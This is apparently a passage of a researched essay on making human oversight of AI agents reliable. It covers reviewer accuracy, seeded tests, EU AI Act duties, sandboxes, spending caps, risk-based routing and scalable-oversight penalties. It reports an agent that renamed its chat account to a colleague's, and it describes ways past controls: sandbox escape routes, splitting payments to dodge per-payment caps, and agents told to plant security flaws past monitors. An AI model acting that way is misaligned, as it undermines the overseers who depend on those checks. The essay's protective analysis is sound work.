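If a rater with accuracy h adopts the answers of an assistant with accuracy a on a random fraction r of items, the rater's accuracy changes by r(a − h). The weakest raters therefore gain most, and raters more accurate than the assistant become less accurate. On items the assistant gets wrong, every rater's accuracy falls from h to (1 − r)h.

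We can apply the model to the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the model, r is the difference between a group's accuracy when the suggestions are right and its accuracy when they are wrong. That gives an r of 60% and an h of 50% for the least experienced radiologists, and an r of 36% and an h of 72% for the most experienced. The table shows what the model predicts if the suggestions are right 90% of the time.

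| Radiologists | Alone | With help, all cases | With help, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 50% | 74% | 20% |
| Most experienced | 72% | 78% | 46% |

These estimates are rough because the model assumes that cases with wrong suggestions are no harder than the others. They suggest that help mainly improves the weakest overseers' accuracy, cutting the gap between the two groups from 22 points to 4. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people who saw an AI system's answers also differed less in accuracy than people who did not. But the least experienced radiologists also become much worse at catching the AI system's mistakes, so help can raise the weakest overseer's average accuracy while lowering the accuracy that can be guaranteed on the worst kind of item.

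How the assistant presents its findings affects how much raters trust it. DeepMind's later paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that AI judges made far fewer mistakes when they had to answer a question themselves before assessing someone else's answer. Weak raters may still struggle, because they have to interpret the evidence themselves.

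Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings based on how confident the AI rater was, which worked better than using either alone. If people never see the cases where the AI rater is confident, nobody will catch its confident mistakes. Sending people a random sample of those cases would help a developer estimate how common the mistakes are.

A developer can measure this kind of reliance by seeding items on which the assistant's advice is deliberately wrong. An ordinary seeded test with a helpful assistant mostly measures the assistant's accuracy, because a rater who copies every answer would score as well as the assistant and might look like one of the best people on the team.

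### Training, rotation and removal

A reviewer who misses things late in a shift needs shorter shifts, while one who can't read shell commands needs training or different work. Screeners at the European airport usually changed position about every 20 minutes, which limited how long anyone watched the X-ray screen. Buser and colleagues did not test whether this rotation improved detection, but it is a sensible precaution because people in Mackworth's experiment had become noticeably worse by their second half-hour.

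Comparing seeded test results by time of day and by kind of error would help a company choose between more breaks and more training for a reviewer. If the reviewer's misses are spread evenly over the day but are mostly data leaks, more breaks probably won't help. After training, the reviewer should be tested on new items, because a higher score on the old ones may only show that the reviewer remembers them.

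Removing someone from the pool can improve the worst case more than anything else. In the earlier example of ten reviewers, letting the tenth go would reduce the largest miss rate from 80% to 5%. In practice, the company knows only the test scores, which are partly luck. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. At the airport, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 tests per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481.

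Low reliability makes the lowest scorers look worse than they are. If the average catch rate is 88% and one person scores 70% on a test with a reliability of 0.7, the best estimate of that person's true rate is 88 − 0.7 × 18, or about 75%. That may still be too low, but the company should confirm the estimate with more tests before dismissing anyone.

Reliability can also fall because people improve. As the airport's screeners found more of the fictional threats, their scores bunched near the top. By the last half-year, scores needed 324 tests to reach a reliability of 0.8, and about 82% of screeners had taken fewer. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling enough results and using a large, representative set of images. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images once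 average scores approach 90%.

People who rarely do the work are the hardest to assess. In the last half-year, a quarter of the airport's screeners took fewer than 100 tests, partly because more of them were working part-time in other areas. A company that judges reviewers only by their measured scores could overlook an occasional weekend reviewer. To avoid this, it could give occasional reviewers extra seeded items, or let them approve only low-risk actions until they have taken enough tests.

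### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

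Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule's value depends on how independent the two checks are.

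None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

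Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, had criticised this kind of rule before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably judge which is which. Green also thought that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem safe and by shifting blame onto the human overseer. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

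Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues that people who design institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny would reduce the damage any one overseer could do. Laux also finds that the Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective.

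Green and Laux partly agree, since both want safeguards around the individual overseer, but Green's demand for evidence is harder to meet. The results on permission prompts and AI advice support the view that people often fail at the tasks Article 14 describes, and people who are aware of automation bias may still not resist it. Performance varies greatly with the task and the design, so the evidence doesn't show that every form of oversight will fail, but an organisation can't assume its own form works without testing it.

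EU aviation rules already tie baggage screeners' training to their measured performance, but Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum miss rate and don't require seeded tests. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to stop the system and never find out that the reviewer approves almost everything. Regulators could close this gap by requiring organisations to report the number of seeded tests, misses and false alarms for each overseer. Organisations would need safeguards against using the figures to rank staff crudely, and regulators would need to check that the test items were hard enough.

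## Limiting the harm a failed reviewer can let through

Even a company that tests its reviewers will sometimes have a bad one on duty. It can prepare by treating the reviewer as one of several layers of protection and calculating how much harm could occur if the reviewer approved everything. This calculation is simple because it doesn't need a miss rate.

### Limits that software enforces

A sandbox blocks some actions even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

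Inside these limits, the agent rarely has to ask permission. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

A limit is independent of the reviewer only if the reviewer can't waive it. Claude Code's users can allow exceptions to its limits, so a tired user can still let the agent exceed them. Anthropic set stricter limits for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because many of its users can't read shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders its user has selected. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and in the original design no part of the system could grant an exception.

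Even a strict limit leaves some harm possible. The agent can still ruin the files in a selected folder unless the user has made the folder read-only, and a setting that forbids deletion still lets the agent overwrite files. An approved server may also offer functions that the company never meant to allow. The limit also depends on the software that enforces it. Anthropic found that long-established isolation tools held up well, while the parts it had written itself were the weakest.

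Isolation has practical drawbacks too. In Cowork's first version, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. The virtual machine also hides the agent from a company's security software, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

### Actions that someone can undo

Approving a bad deletion does little damage if the company keeps old versions of its files and the agent can't delete them. But many actions affect things outside the systems the company can restore.

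*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to trace each error to its origin. Restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague a question over a company's chat system. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account name back. Restored agents can also repeat payments because they no longer have a record of making them.

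Undoing an action also requires someone to notice the problem in time. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run's length. Backups that cover only the last few steps would often have been made after the error entered. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged that something was wrong, but none of the responses removed the error.

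A company can count on reversing a change only if the change was made within a system it controls and it still has the old version. Restoring that version may also discard good work done since the mistake.

### Delays, spending caps and refusal by default

A delay gives people time to cancel an action that a reviewer wrongly approved. Suppose a payment waits 24 hours in a queue that three people can see, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a bad one. They will cancel 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the bad payments. If nobody checks the queue, the delay only postpones the harm. The delay also slows down every harmless payment.

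A spending cap of, say, $2,000 a day limits what an agent can spend even if inattentive reviewers approve everything. The cap has to cover total spending, because an agent could get around a limit on single payments by splitting a $10,000 purchase into 100 payments of $100.

A daily spending cap has to leave room for legitimate spending. If a company's agent needs to spend $5,000 a day to do its work, the cap can't be lower than that, so the company has to accept a possible loss of at least $5,000 a day. Similar caps can limit how many emails an agent sends or how many customer records it reads. Caps are less useful when a single action, such as leaking one password, may do serious harm.

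The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If unanswered requests go ahead, a reviewer who has left the desk is as dangerous as one who approves everything. If they are blocked, the miss rate on unanswered requests is zero, but the false alarm rate is 100%. With 100 requests a day, one of them harmful, a reviewer who answers a random 80 would leave an average of 19.8 harmless requests blocked.

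Refusal by default protects against an absent reviewer but not against one who clicks "yes" without reading. It may encourage careless approval if colleagues complain about blocked work. It also needs exceptions where doing nothing is dangerous, as in Irving and Askell's example of a driver whose brakes have failed. For those cases, the company should choose a safe fallback in advance.

### Sending risky cases to more people

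A company can concentrate its reviewers on the cases most likely to be bad instead of checking everything equally. The best evidence for this comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported interim results for about 80,000 women in a randomized screening trial. Half had normal screening. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or more.

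| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the normal group, but found 244 cancers compared with 203. Of the 244, 36 were in scans that only one radiologist read. If every radiologist who read alone had missed every cancer, the programme would have missed about 15% of the 244.

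Two other rules protected against inexperienced readers and software faults. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of the 16. When the AI system failed to score a scan, which happened 306 times, the scan received the normal double reading, so a fault in the scoring software led to more checking.

The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 105,934 women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The 12% difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs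 from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But that interval excludes an increase of more than 20%, which is what the researchers had set out to rule out.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the normal screening group, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both. The trial can't show how much of this gain came from routing and how much from the marks on the scans. It also provides little evidence about weak readers. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and the trial used one AI system and one type of scanner in one country.

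At least one radiologist still read every scan. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, by contrast, low-risk scans were left entirely to the AI system. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a larger increase than the researchers had been prepared to accept.

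Sending only some of an AI agent's actions to human review can reduce the damage from a weak reviewer if the time saved is used for a second reviewer or a better one. Otherwise it may do little. Suppose software sends 90% of harmful actions to one reviewer and lets the rest through. If the reviewer misses 12.5% of the harmful actions they see, 21% of all harmful actions get through. If the reviewer misses 80%, 82% get through. Any deployment scheme that sends a few suspicious actions to human auditors depends on those auditors being right.

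### Asking people only what they can answer

Some overseers fail because the question covers several fields and they know only one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each expert a narrower question. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

The method measures an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For each question, the developer asks one randomly chosen expert whether the right answer is the one in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, and the "no" cases need a new formula.

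Let A be the AI system's accuracy and q the share of these cases in which it avoids the ruled-out answer. The system always avoids it when it is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this is the one the expert ruled out is 1/(K − 1). So q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The estimate is unbiased (right on average), even though no expert had to know the full answer.

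The method needs more answers than full labelling does. Matching the precision of n fully labelled questions takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many answers with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. In a test on medical abstracts, the method estimated accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. In a small test with 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the first had a standard error of about 16 points.

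These tests generated the experts' answers from known labels, so they don't show how real experts would perform. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure, and one careless expert can distort the accuracy estimate considerably. Suppose there are four equally common answers, the AI system is 70% accurate in every field, and one of the four experts always says "no". That expert will sometimes rule out the right answer, so the formula will count some correct responses as wrong and the estimate will fall from 70% to 56%. If all four always say "no", it will fall to 25% however good the system is.

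The estimate describes average performance, so it could help a company decide how much freedom to give an agent, but it can't establish that a particular action is safe to approve. The same division of labour might also suit reviews of single actions, with a database administrator checking whether a backup exists and a network engineer checking where the data will go.

### Turning doubts into a penalty

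Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use overseers' scores to make an agent more cautious. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Each overseer, which may be a person or an AI model, also scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default:

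penalty = |q₁(action) − q₁(default)| + |q₂(action) − q₂(default)| + …

The system then picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where a higher λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose a harmful action scores 0.6 higher than the default for usefulness, and three overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the system picks the default if λ is at least 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

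Now suppose overseer i's scores can be wrong, but never by more than σᵢ. Each term in the penalty compares two scores, and both could be wrong, so the term can be off by at most 2σᵢ. Adding these up gives the paper's lemma that the penalty is off by at most twice the sum of the overseers' error bounds. If each bound in the example is 0.05, the penalty could be 0.3 too low. It is still at least 0.5, and the system can allow for the errors by raising λ to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If each bound is 0.15, the lemma's limit on the error is 0.9, which is more than the entire penalty of 0.8, so the lemma no longer guarantees that any λ will be enough.

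One overseer without an error bound has the same effect, because it makes the sum of the bounds infinite. Suppose only the third overseer would normally recognise a certain danger, but that overseer carelessly gives the harmful action and the default the same score. If the other two also score them equally, the penalty is zero and the system chooses the harmful action at every λ. The third overseer could also give a harmless action such an extreme score that the system never chooses it.

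The failed overseer can't cancel the others' objections, though, because no term in the penalty can be negative. In the first example, the other two overseers contribute 0.3, or at least 0.1 after allowing for their errors, so a λ of 6 would still block the harmful action, but it also blocks many useful ones. A company can therefore restore the guarantee against harm by making sure that, whichever overseer fails, the others would object strongly enough to every harmful action.

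Nobody has to choose λ in advance. After each action the system adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target loss rate and η sets the size of the step. Harm therefore makes the system more cautious, and safe actions gradually relax it. If λ starts at zero and no harmful action can win once λ reaches λ_safe, the average loss over T actions is at most

α + (λ_safe/η + 1)/T

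With η = 0.3 and 300 actions, the second term is 1.7 percentage points when λ_safe is 1.2 and 7 points when λ_safe is 6. Weak overseers therefore make the guarantee take effect more slowly, but they don't change the long-run target.

This second guarantee depends on someone reporting afterwards whether each action caused harm. If that person misses 80% of the harm, the actual long-run rate can be five times the target. If they never report any harm, λ keeps falling until the overseers' scores no longer affect what the system does. The weakest overseer may therefore be the person who reports harm rather than one of those who score the actions.

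Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three fixes for each, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a smaller model scored the fixes. The safe default was the fix written with the least effort, which never contained a planted flaw.

| Method | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved |
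|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the default. The researchers also knew which fixes contained flaws and gave the system perfect feedback. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate and learns from harm that has already happened.

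### What each layer is worth

Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions a day and fixed limits stop 8. The other 2 go to one of the ten reviewers from the earlier example. On average these reviewers miss 12.5% of bad items, and the weakest misses 80%. An average reviewer therefore lets through 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 harmful actions a day, the weakest lets through 1.6, and a reviewer who approves everything lets through 2.

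If a cap limits the loss from each action to $1,000, the expected daily loss is at most $250 with an average reviewer and $1,600 with the weakest. The worst-case daily loss, when the reviewer misses both actions, is $2,000 whoever is on duty. The table shows how these three losses change when the company improves one layer at a time.

| Change | Average reviewer | Weakest reviewer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
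| None | $250 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Nine good reviewers miss 1% instead of 5% | $178 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Weakest reviewer misses 40% instead of 80% | $170 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Limits stop 9 actions instead of 8 | $125 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Cap is $500 instead of $1,000 | $125 | $800 | $1,000 |

Stopping one more action or halving the cap helps the most, because either change halves all three figures. Training reviewers does not change the worst case. Requiring approval from several reviewers would also lower the expected losses, but the worst case would still be $2,000 if all of them failed.

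How much a better limit helps depends on how many actions the existing limits stop. Stopping 9 of 10 actions instead of 8 halves the number that reach the reviewer, while stopping 3 instead of 2 cuts it only from 8 to 7. A company with weak limits might therefore get more from lowering the cap first.

The expected losses are less certain than the worst case. Fixed limits probably stop the more obviously harmful actions, such as deleting a system folder, so the 2 remaining actions may be unusually hard to recognise as harmful. If an average reviewer missed half of them, the expected loss would be $1,000 instead of $250.

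A weakness of the worst-case estimate is that it assumes only 2 harmful actions a day get past the limits. If the agent attempted 40 in a day and the limits still stopped 80%, 8 would reach the reviewer and the loss could be $8,000. A cap on total daily losses would remove the need for that assumption, if the company could set it low enough without stopping legitimate work.

### When users switch the limits off

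The main objection to strict limits is that they make an agent less useful, so people turn them off. In the example, doing so in even a minority of sessions can cancel the benefit. Suppose users disable both the limits and the review in a quarter of sessions, about the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions and only the $1,000 cap remains in force, the expected daily loss with an average reviewer rises from $250 to about $2,690.

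Looser limits that stop only 7 of the 10 actions would give an expected loss of $375 if everyone left them on. The stricter limits are worse than this if they lead people to switch off protection in more than about 1.3% of sessions, or about 9.5% with the weakest reviewer.

One answer is to stop users from turning the limits off, as Anthropic did with Cowork's original virtual machine. That works where an administrator controls the software, but people who can't get their work done may switch to a tool with no limits. Another is to choose limits that save users effort. Claude Code's sandbox is stricter than a prompt that people approve without reading, yet it interrupts them far less. A company could also allow narrow, temporary exceptions, such as access to one extra server for an hour, so that nobody has to disable the whole sandbox to finish one task.

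How much usefulness to give up for these limits depends on how much harm the agent could do. An agent that edits drafts may need little more than version history, while one that can move customers' money justifies limits that users find annoying. A worst-case figure applies only to work done with the limits on, so the company should measure what share of its agents' work is done that way.
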